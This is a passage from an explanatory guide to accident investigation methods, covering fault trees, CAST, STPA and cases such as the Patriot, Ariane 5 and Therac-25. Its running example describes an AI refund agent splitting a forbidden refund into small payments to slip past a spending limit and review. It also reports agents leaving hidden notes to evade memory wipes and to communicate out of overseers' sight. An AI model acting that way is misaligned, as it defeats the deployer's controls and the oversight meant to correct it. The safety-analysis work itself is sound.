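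One beginner mistakenly treated the soldiers' ignorance as a cause of the receiver's calculation, but the receiver would have calculated the same position whatever they knew. Their ignorance explains why they sent that position. Similarly, the shop's assumption explains why it left the order limit off, not why the tool checked payments one at a time. When a failure involves a mismatch, the arrow from the false belief should lead to something a person did or neglected to do.

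### Fault trees

A why-because graph explains one failure that has already happened, while a fault tree shows all the realistic ways a certain kind of failure could happen. Engineers can therefore draw a fault tree before anything goes wrong. The standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), was written for the American nuclear regulator, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

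The analyst writes the failure at the top and works downwards through its immediate causes, joining them with gates. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Here is a tree for the shop:

- **A forbidden refund reaches a customer** (AND)
  - The agent tries to pay a forbidden refund
  - The spending limit does not stop it (OR)
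    - The limit fails for its own reasons, such as a missing delivery date
    - The agent splits the refund
  - The review does not stop it (OR)
    - The reviewer overlooks a payment that is too large
    - The agent splits the refund

The split refund belongs in the fault tree even though the tool works as designed when it accepts five small payments. Under what Stamatelatos and colleagues call the "No Miracles Rule", if a part passes a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it will work normally. An analyst who listed only broken parts would miss most mismatches.

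Suppose the agent tries to pay a forbidden refund, and each of the two safeguards misses 1 in 100 such refunds. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

But both safeguards depend on the assumption that a refund is one payment. Suppose that this is false 5% of the time, and that both safeguards fail whenever it is false. For the other 95%, the earlier calculation still holds. The chance that both fail is therefore

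0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.050095,

which is about 5%, or some 500 times higher than 1 in 10,000. The shop effectively has one safeguard, and it fails about one time in 20.

Measuring each safeguard more carefully would not reveal the problem. Each safeguard fails on about 6% of all forbidden refunds (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Multiplying the two correct figures puts the chance that both fail at about 1 in 280, which is still 14 times too low, because multiplication only works if the failures are independent.

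The tree also shows which correction is worth making. If the reviewer became ten times more careful about large payments, the overall chance would fall from 5.01% to 5.00%. If the shop switched on the order limit, so that splitting a refund no longer defeated the tool, the chance would fall to about 0.01 × 0.06, or 1 in 1,700.

This is a common-cause failure, and adding more copies of the same safeguard does little to prevent it. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three components that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, that chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

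The inputs are usually the weakest part of such arithmetic. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is sound only if the assumption fails much less often than once in 10,000 refunds. Before the incident, nobody at the shop had evidence for that, so they had reason to doubt the estimate even though they could not have known that the assumption was false 5% of the time.

A more basic problem is that a tree contains only the assumptions someone thought to include. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. If the shop had drawn its tree before the incident and left out split refunds, the tree would have looked complete and given an answer of 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer's fault tree for the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, apparently left out errors in the machine's software.

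An assumption can go unnoticed even when it is in the tree. If one analyst writes "agent splits refund" under the spending limit and another describes the same event as "several payments on one order" under the review, a computer will treat them as separate events and multiply their probabilities. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that inconsistent names can make a single failure look like a double failure. It helps to list what must be true for each safeguard to work, using the same words for the same condition each time.

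### Where to stop

Anna stopped at staff costs, but she could have gone on to the shop's competitors, the price of coats and the state of the economy. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that finding causes after an accident always depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop. Why-because analysis doesn't include such a rule, and only one of the two beginners Ladkin studied asked why the soldier had changed the battery. Ladkin wrote in 2005 that researchers had not agreed on any stopping rule, though stopping at pilot error was a notorious one.

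People sometimes stop looking for further causes because the evidence runs out, as it did for outsiders who wanted to know why OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue, or because they reach a familiar explanation that nobody will question. Often they stop at the edge of their own organisation, with an explanation that is both true and convenient. For example, the shop's analyst might stop at "the agent split the payments", since the agent is the provider's product, while the provider's analyst might stop at "the customer left the order limit off".

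An analysis can also go too deep. Stamatelatos and colleagues had seen more fault trees with too much detail than with too little. A valve may have over 100 parts, but a tree that lists them all makes the valve itself hard to find, and good data on the parts is seldom available. They advise going far enough to show what the components depend on, but no further than the data and the purpose of the analysis justify. For the shop, that means going at least as far as the assumption behind both safeguards.

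### How hindsight affects the search

Investigators are tempted to stop at human error partly because the error looks obvious afterwards. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford students. The students heard evidence about whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge over the winter, in case ice or debris jammed under it and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood. The others acted as jurors after a flood and were told to judge the city by what it had known at the time. Only 24% of the planners would have hired the operator, but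 57% of the jurors thought the city should have done so.

Half of the jurors were also warned about hindsight and asked to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these jurors, 56% still blamed the city, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. A trial might encourage people to look for someone to blame, which could explain part of the gap between jurors and planners. But experiments with doctors have found similar effects without a trial.

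Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, asked 191 Dutch physicians to judge descriptions of medical care. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% rated the care as adequate when they did not know how the patient had fared. For the same care, that rose to 88% when they read that the patient did well and fell to 44% when they read that the patient did badly. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical*, asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors' decisions out of ten, where six is a pass. They gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. These results mostly show outcome bias, the judging of a decision by its result, but an investigator is exposed to hindsight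 bias as well.

The effect does not appear everywhere. Plaum and colleagues found none in a headache case where the care was excellent. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what had happened. This shift in memory supports the advice to interview witnesses before showing them the logs.

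The incident report lists the five payments together, so the pattern is obvious, but the reviewer saw them that morning mixed in with 300 others. To judge the reviewer fairly, an investigator at the shop could give the original list to colleagues who have not heard about the incident and count how many notice anything. If most of them also approve the payments, telling the reviewer to be more careful will achieve very little.

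### Whether a complex failure has a root cause

Some critics think the search for a root cause is misguided. In his short essay *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998), a physician, calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Hospitals, power stations and transport networks have so many layers of defence that a single fault rarely causes an accident. An accident takes several faults, each necessary and none sufficient without the others. Cook argues that choosing one as the root cause satisfies a social need to blame something specific but explains little about how the system failed.

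The argument has been popular among people who run large software systems. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) adopts Cook's view and half-jokingly blames Newton and Descartes for the habit of looking for one cause. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) argues that root cause analysis is based on a mistaken model of how complex systems fail, even though the official British guide it discusses does look for more than one cause.

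This dispute is partly about what "root cause analysis" means. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) write in *The problem with root cause analysis* that in healthcare the term covers a range of tools for finding out how and why something happened. Cook is right that "the root cause" in the singular is usually a mistake, and the history of the Mars Climate Orbiter's definitions supports him. But if every contributing fault was necessary, each one passes the counterfactual test. Cook's premise is therefore a good argument for listing several root causes, but a poor argument against looking for them.

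Cook's objection to the usual remedies is harder to answer. The flaws in a complex system keep changing, so the same accident is already unlikely to happen again. Each new safeguard also adds complexity and new ways to fail. A fix that stops only a £240 refund split into five parts would be nearly useless, so the definition of a root cause also covers similar failures.

In practice, an analysis has to stop where somebody can change something, which answers both Cook and the stopping problem. Choosing root causes is therefore partly a decision about what to change, and investigators should admit this. The shop can switch on the order limit, add totals to the reviewer's list and tell the agent the policy. It cannot retrain the model, so its analysis may reasonably stop at the agent's response to a rejected payment. The provider can continue and ask whether training rewarded the agent for getting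 round obstacles, as OpenAI found had happened with its own agents.

Even good corrections introduce new assumptions. An order limit and a list with totals are both based on the assumption that money leaves the shop only as refunds. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers, it may try those next, so the shop should add them to the fault tree before it declares the problem solved.

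## Analysing who controlled what and what they believed

The cause graph for the online shop ends at the assumption that every refund would be one payment. It does not explain why the shop still believed this after an AI agent took over refunds, or who could have noticed that it was no longer true. Nancy Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for answering such questions. Investigators using it treat an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. They examine what everyone with some control over the system, from the operator to the regulator, believed and why.

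Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes nine steps, which boil down to five:

1. State the loss and the hazard. The loss is the harm itself, such as a death. The hazard is the state of the system that made the harm possible. Turning the hazard round gives a safety constraint, a rule that the system should have kept to.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who could give instructions to whom, and what information came back.
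3. Take each controller in turn. Work out what it should have done, what it did, and why that made sense at the time.
4. Look for flaws that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or safeguards that have weakened over the years.
5. Recommend changes.

Analysts still draw up a timeline. In Leveson's account of accidents, there is no "root cause", only a control structure that was not good enough. Her objection to the term, like Cook's, is mostly a matter of vocabulary.

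### A take-off from the wrong runway

In August 2006, Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off before dawn from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, analysed the accident with CAST, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses his analysis as a teaching example.

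The hazard was an aircraft using the wrong runway, and the analysis starts with the pilots, who were closest to it. The controller had told them to go to runway 22, but they took off from runway 26. They did not check the signs or compare their compass with the runway's heading, and they had been chatting when the rules required them to talk only about the flight. An investigator could stop there and blame the pilots.

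A CAST analysis must explain why the mistake made sense to the crew. Construction had changed the route to runway 22, but their chart still showed the old one. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and the two runways looked very similar from where they were. The runway they were on was unlit, but this did not alarm them because they believed lights were out all over the airport.

Nobody had told the pilots about the new route. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but Comair did not put it in the pilots' flight papers because it trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices. The broadcast left some out. The airport's managers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office that supervised the construction believed that the notices would make the differences clear. The managers also believed that confused pilots would tell them, but they had set up no way for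 pilots to do so.

Each organisation relied on notices without checking that they reached the cockpit, a flaw that more pilot training would not fix. It appears only in the fourth step because it does not lie with any single controller.

### How a process model goes wrong

The process model is the most useful part of CAST for finding a mismatch. It covers the current state of what is being controlled, how it works, and how its state can change. A thermostat's model needs to include little more than the current and target temperatures, while an oil refinery manager's model needs to include how well staff maintain the safety equipment and follow the rules. Leveson argues that wrong process models usually explain accidents in which parts interact badly although none has failed.

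A wrong model can lead a controller to take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. The model can go wrong in several ways, and the examples below all come from Leveson's book.

| What happened to the model | Example | What the investigator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| It was never correct | A launch rocket's computer used mistyped data, and the mission lost a Milstar military satellite. Each team thought another had tested the software with the real data | Who checked the belief at the start? |
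| It was correct once, but nobody updated it | Pacemaker designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. Doctors later used the devices in children | What changed, and who should have passed it on? |
| Feedback was missing | Before a crash near Cali in Colombia, the cockpit display had dropped the points on the route that the aircraft had already passed. The pilots did not realise that the one they were looking for was behind them | What information would have exposed the error? |
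| The controller misread the feedback | The control software of the first Ariane 5 rocket read an error message as flight data and moved the engine nozzles dangerously | Why did the signal seem to mean something else? |

A deployer's false assumption is a flaw in the deployer's process model, and the right fix depends on the kind of flaw. The shop's belief about refunds was out of date, and the reviewer's list gave no feedback that could have exposed this. Telling the managers that refunds can come in several payments would correct their belief. Adding order totals to the list would also help them notice the next time the agent does something unexpected.

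Two parties that control parts of a system can also hold incompatible models of it. Before the Lexington crash, national air traffic managers had said orally that two controllers should staff the tower, and they believed this was clear. The local managers took it as a preference. One controller was on duty that morning, covering both the tower and the radar. Investigators who interviewed only the national managers would have found a sensible staffing policy, but not how the local managers had understood it. The same thing can easily happen when a provider mentions a limit in its instructions and a deployer reads it as advice.

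Investigators can easily attribute beliefs to people without evidence. If the only evidence that the reviewer thought the payments were fine is that she approved them, saying she believed it just restates the approval. An investigator needs separate evidence, such as an e-mail, a training manual, an interview or similar decisions on other days. The investigator should also ask what information the reviewer could realistically have used, since an order total that was hard to find in another database would not have helped someone with 300 payments to check.

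### The misnamed cities on Google Maps

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) offers a rare chance to compare CAST with an ordinary root cause analysis of the same incident at Google. Ruben Barroso, an engineer who helps keep Google's services reliable, presented both analyses at the engineering conference SREcon in March 2026. Barroso says the company has used CAST on major incidents for three years.

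Google Maps had imported a set of city names from the US Census Bureau. The bureau adds terms to some names that make sense only to statisticians, so Indianapolis was listed as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The dataset passed Google's evaluation, and people began asking on Reddit why "(balance)" had appeared next to certain cities. Staff corrected some names by hand and then restored the earlier version of the dataset.

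The original analysis identified two root causes. Google's evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names, and the policy for importing data did not specify which states the specialists should sample. The proposed fixes therefore included automatic checks for odd names and characters, a block on publishing large datasets with naming problems, and a rule that someone look at prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville.

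The CAST analysis found that the team responsible for the import policy had believed it would catch any problem in the census data. Earlier datasets had been uniform across the country, and the team had never imported census data with city names. The team's process model had therefore been correct for the earlier datasets, but nobody updated it for the new census data.

Some arithmetic shows how much this belief mattered. If the naming problem had affected every state, checking almost any one of them would have revealed it. But an earlier version of the talk, which Barroso (2025) gave at MIT under the same title, shows misnamed cities in six states and correct names in the other 44. Someone who checked five states at random would have missed all six about half the time:

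(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.51.

Checking ten states would still have missed the local faults about a quarter of the time. Sampling was therefore a poor safeguard for this data, though it would have been reasonable if the data had been the same everywhere.

The original analysis listed "quick rollback" among the things that had gone well, but the CAST analysis found that the engineers took a long time over it. They weren't sure how large the problem was or whether they or the import team should deal with it. Problems are common where groups share work like this. Leveson cites a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened where two groups' activities overlapped, although such areas made up only a small part of the work.

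| | Original root cause analysis | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Why the names got through | The tool had no check for them, and the policy had no sampling rule | The import team believed its policy would catch any problem, as it had with uniform data |
| The rollback | Quick | Slow, because the scale of the problem and the division of work were unclear |
| Wider conditions | Not among the root causes | Datasets had grown over time, which weakened the controls on them |
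| Areas to improve | Tooling and evaluation | Tooling, evaluation and incident response |

Barroso concludes that CAST produced much better lessons and recommendations. The rollback is good evidence for this, because a team that believes its response was quick has no reason to improve it. The rest of the comparison is less convincing. Barroso prefers CAST and presented both sides. The slides also list each original fix but give CAST's improvements only by area, so a reader can't compare them properly. Barroso's summary describes root cause analysis as "technical only", although the original fixes included organisational changes such as a sampling policy and a team to review important datasets.

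The two versions of the talk also differ about what the engineers believed. In the 2025 version, they expected a rollback to take a long time and manual corrections to be quick. In the 2026 version, they thought the dataset did not need a rollback. Both accounts may be true, but the first suggests making rollbacks faster, while the second suggests a clearer rule about when to use one. Even a careful analyst can simplify a belief when turning it into a diagram, so recording the evidence next to each belief helps.

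### AcciMap and FRAM

CAST is one of several methods for analysing a whole system. Another is AcciMap, developed by Jens Rasmussen, which arranges the causes of an accident in layers on a single page. Government is usually at the top, followed by regulators, company management and staff, with physical events and equipment at the bottom. Arrows show how a decision in one layer affected another. For the shop, one arrow could run from pressure to cut costs to the purchase of the agent, and another from the purchase to the reviewer's 300 payments. An investigator using CAST would record cost pressure as part of a decision's context. AcciMap shows the path from the pressure to the refund, which makes the connection easier to explain to a manager or a minister. But it has no fixed place for what each person believed, so an investigator can leave out a false assumption without noticing.

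The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which starts from how people do a job on ordinary days. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each one's input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then asks how each function normally varies and how several variations could combine. The shop's reviewer might notice five payments to the same customer on a quiet morning but not on a busy one. The agent might split a refund on some days and offer £50 on others. Each variation may be harmless alone, and FRAM is good at finding harmful combinations. CAST can miss them if the analyst asks only about the day of the accident. FRAM's weakness is that almost everything varies, so it can be difficult to tell which variation needs fixing.

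Researchers have compared methods by applying several to the same accident. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) used AcciMap, STAMP (the theory behind CAST) and HFACS, a classification of human errors, to analyse a New Zealand canyon trip in which six students and their teacher drowned. The three methods gave considerably different results. Underwood and Waterson (2014) analysed the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England with AcciMap, STAMP and a method based on the Swiss cheese model. They found that all three could be used to take account of the whole system. Systems theory was clearest in STAMP, but findings were presented more concisely with the other two, and they considered the Swiss cheese model still worth using.

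One accident is a small sample, and the person applying a method may affect the results as much as the method does. Comparing methods also does not show whether two people using CAST separately would agree. For most investigations, it is sensible to use CAST to choose the questions and something like an AcciMap to present the answers.

### CAST applied to an AI system

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has tried CAST on AI incidents. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, first examined 100 cases from a public database of harms and near misses. They identified 14 hazards and seven kinds of loss. Injury and property damage were the most common losses, and others included loss of freedom or income. None of the hazards or losses was unique to AI, but the researchers suggest that the way a system gets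 into a dangerous state, and how to prevent it, can be.

They then used CAST on an American programme that gave extra care to patients with complex needs. A health system chose the patients with an algorithm that predicted their future medical costs from past insurance claims. It automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Black patients tended to use less medical care for the same needs, so they cost less and got lower scores. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

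The algorithm was predicting costs, as its developers had designed it to. The mismatch was the administrators' assumption that predicted costs were a good measure of medical need. Walsh and Schulker examined each controller:

- The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see.
- The engineers chose costs partly because they had no better measure of need, and knew too little about the medical and social context.
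- The doctors trusted the scores and may have shared the same bias.

None of them had information about how well the model worked once the hospitals were using it. A regular count of chronic illnesses among enrolled patients, broken down by race, could have exposed the difference.

The researchers recommend collecting and publishing such results, having the model predict something closer to health, and involving medical experts and a wider range of people in the design. They also consider giving doctors the final decision, but warn that this would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

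Some of this is a hypothesis about what people believed, because the slides include no interviews or documents showing that the doctors trusted the scores. Kroll and colleagues add that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that using costs as the measure hid it. Their mistake is therefore harder to explain as a lack of awareness of bias, and a general reminder about it would probably not have helped them.

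### Looking for the same flaws before an accident

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method related to CAST that analysts use before anything has gone wrong. Like CAST, it starts with losses, hazards and a control diagram. For each instruction a controller can give, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst considers why each dangerous case might happen, including which false beliefs could lead to it.

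*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI company where an agent the company does not fully trust helps with research. The company regularly wipes the agent's memory so that it cannot build up a plan over several tasks. One way the agent could get around this is by leaving notes for itself in ordinary files, which would work because the designers assumed it would use the files only for its work.

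About eight months after Mylius published this, OpenAI's agents started leaving notes on a server that the company had expected them to use only for software packages. Mylius's agent was writing to itself and OpenAI's were writing to one another, but the designers' false assumption was nearly the same. An STPA also produces many scenarios that never happen, so one good match does not show how well it predicts. The match does suggest that asking who could read the agents' writing would have taken little effort. A company could list every place where an agent can write and who else can read it.

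If a company did an STPA before an incident, investigators already have a control diagram and a list of dangerous actions, and can begin by asking which part of them was wrong.

AI complicates the diagram because an AI system can be a controller, a controlled process or both, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The shop's agent controls refunds while the shop controls the agent, so the analyst has to consider what each believes about the other. Their framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, which are increasingly common and the kind OpenAI had trouble with.

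### Objections to the method

One objection is that this analysis takes too much effort. The Comair analysis covers about ten people and organisations, each with its own duties, beliefs and circumstances. Mylius replies that analysts can start with the worst losses, and that Google got useful results from a trial of STPA with two engineers working part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is promising, but it relies partly on the judgement of people with an interest in the method, since one author of Google's account also co-wrote the STPA handbook. For a £240 refund, a cause graph and a few questions about beliefs would be enough.

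The results also depend on the analyst, who chooses which controllers to include and infers what they were thinking. Mylius defends expert judgement by arguing that data on serious AI risks are too sparse for reliable numbers. This answers people who would prefer a probability, but it doesn't address the worry that another expert would reach a different conclusion. It would help to have two people analyse an incident separately and compare their findings before either sees the other's diagram. Until that becomes common, readers should trust the parts of a CAST report based on documents and interviews more than those based on the analyst's sense of what people must have believed.

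The hardest objection to answer is that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries it sets. Kroll and colleagues warn that a system can easily be capable of more behaviours than people assume. A control diagram has the same limit. OpenAI thought its agents were isolated from one another, so a diagram based on its beliefs would have had no line between them, and nobody would have asked what might pass between them.

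CAST partly solves this problem after an accident. The analyst starts with the physical events and adds people and organisations until the analysis explains why each safeguard was inadequate. If messages between agents played a part, the analyst would have to add the missing line to the diagram. Before an accident, no event forces anyone to do this. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a safety analysis so that people can find and revisit them when conditions change, but people can only record assumptions they notice making. To look for the others, the analyst can show the diagram to people who use or attack the system and ask which lines are missing.

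## Comparing what a system was built to do with what its operators assumed

People often fail to notice their own assumptions, but a design usually contains evidence of the conditions it needs, such as the largest number a program can store or the longest test its engineers ran. An investigator can therefore start by listing those conditions, then find out what the deployer believed about each one. The table applies this method to the payment tool at the online shop.

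| Entry | Where to look | The shop's payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Designed function | Specifications, contracts, instructions for use | Reject any single payment over £50 on a late return |
| Condition it depends on | Code, test reports, design notes | Whoever pays a refund does so in one go |
| Matching deployer assumption | Interviews, e-mails, risk assessments, settings | The tool stops any refund over £50 |
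| Evidence for each | Documents from before the failure, where possible | The provider's instructions explain that the limit applies to each payment; the shop left the order limit off |
| When they parted | Change logs, purchase records, early usage data | When the agent took over from staff who never split refunds |
| Who could have noticed | The control diagram | The manager who set up the tool; the reviewer, if her list had included order totals |

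The condition has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. Anyone with the bank records can check whether each refund was one payment, but "staff use the tool properly" is too vague to check. The date when the condition stopped being met matters because a wrong assumption can be harmless for years. The shop was wrong about its tool from the start, but this did no harm while human staff paid each refund in one go. If there is no evidence of what the deployer believed, the investigator should leave the entry blank and find someone to ask.

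The same entries fit four well-known accidents, which involved a missile battery, a rocket, a radiotherapy machine and an airliner.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), its investigative agency, to find out why.

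According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), engineers originally designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour in Europe. A battery would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries guarded fixed sites against Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

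When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. If the gate was empty, the system dropped the target. The prediction depended on the target's speed and on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since it last started. It multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds, but 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers truncated it.

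Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored number was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Every tenth of a second was therefore too short by

0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

At 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, a Scud travels about 575 metres in that time, but GAO's table gives the shift in the range gate as 687 metres. Dividing 687 metres by GAO's more exact time error of 0.3433 seconds gives a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, and the other rows of the table give nearly the same speed. GAO apparently assumed a higher Scud speed in the table than in the text.

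The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after eight hours, and Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100 hours.

This explanation is incomplete, because a computer tracking a missile needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If both pulse times are too short by the same tiny fraction, the error nearly cancels. For pulses one second apart, the computer would misplace a Scud by less than two millimetres. Skeel found that programmers adapting the software for fast missiles had added a more accurate time conversion but had not used it everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error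 of a third of a second. Skeel does not name a source for this and GAO does not mention it, but it explains why the error did not cancel. The accident therefore resulted from both a mismatch between the system's design and its operators' assumptions about running time, and an unfinished software repair.

The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. But they never used the data to calculate how long a battery could safely run, although the arithmetic is simple (8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours). On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify a number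 of hours.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), it had been in Riyadh since the 24th but did not have the highest delivery priority. In the meantime, restarting the battery would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

GAO lists interviews with the project office, software maintainers and Army headquarters, but none with the battery's crew. The crew may never have seen the warning, or may have read it and decided that 100 hours was not "very long". Saǧlam writes that the operators were expecting the Scud, because a unit further forward had tracked it, but saw no sign of it on their screen. Better records might have exposed the problem earlier. The Israelis used portable data recorders, but American commanders had decided against them for fear that they would shut the system down.

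### The first flight of Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Two identical units, one active and one spare, measured its orientation and movement using software almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in a function that aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

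The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. This shut down the spare unit, then the active one about 0.05 seconds later. The function served no purpose at that point and would have stopped running about ten seconds later.

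The units shut down because their specification required it after any software error. The engineers who wrote this requirement had random hardware faults in mind, and a spare unit protects well against those. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so this was a common-cause failure and the spare gave no protection.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. To keep the computer's workload within a target of 80%, they protected only four. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

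Because the specification did not include the new trajectory, the tests of the units didn't either. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use a software substitute. Their reasons were technically sound, and one was that they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

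### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no authority officially investigated the accidents. The best account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner had to infer much about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the software.

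An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept it safe. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of these and relied on software instead. Both models contained the programming error implicated in the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas, but it had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the interlocks limited its effects. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence that the software was safe with interlocks, but AECL had no such evidence about the software on its own.

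AECL should have examined this difference in its 1983 safety analysis. Instead, it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. In its fault tree, AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the chance that it would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

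It is hard to see what could have justified these figures. Suppose the figure for the wrong mode means 4 failures per billion treatments. After *n* treatments without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so AECL would have needed about 750 million treatments without this failure. At 30 treatments a day for 250 days a year, the 11 machines in use would have taken about 9,000 years to give that many. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

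The hospitals believed an overdose was impossible. When the first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician said this could not happen. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it properly, and its engineers said no.

In July 1985 AECL learned of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, which it blamed on a faulty switch. By October the Georgia patient had sued. In November, before four of the six overdoses, a Canadian regulator asked AECL for extra hardware interlocks. Yet in February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, and in March it told the hospital in Tyler much the same. The hospitals' assumption therefore came largely from AECL, and no hospital could easily test it without hearing from the others.

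### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, one flown by Lion Air and the other by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high relative to the oncoming air, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from one without checking it against the other.

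Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions at fairly high speeds. During development, it extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more control over the stabilizer, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the KC-46, a military tanker, was enough to show it was safe, although the MAX version differed in key ways.

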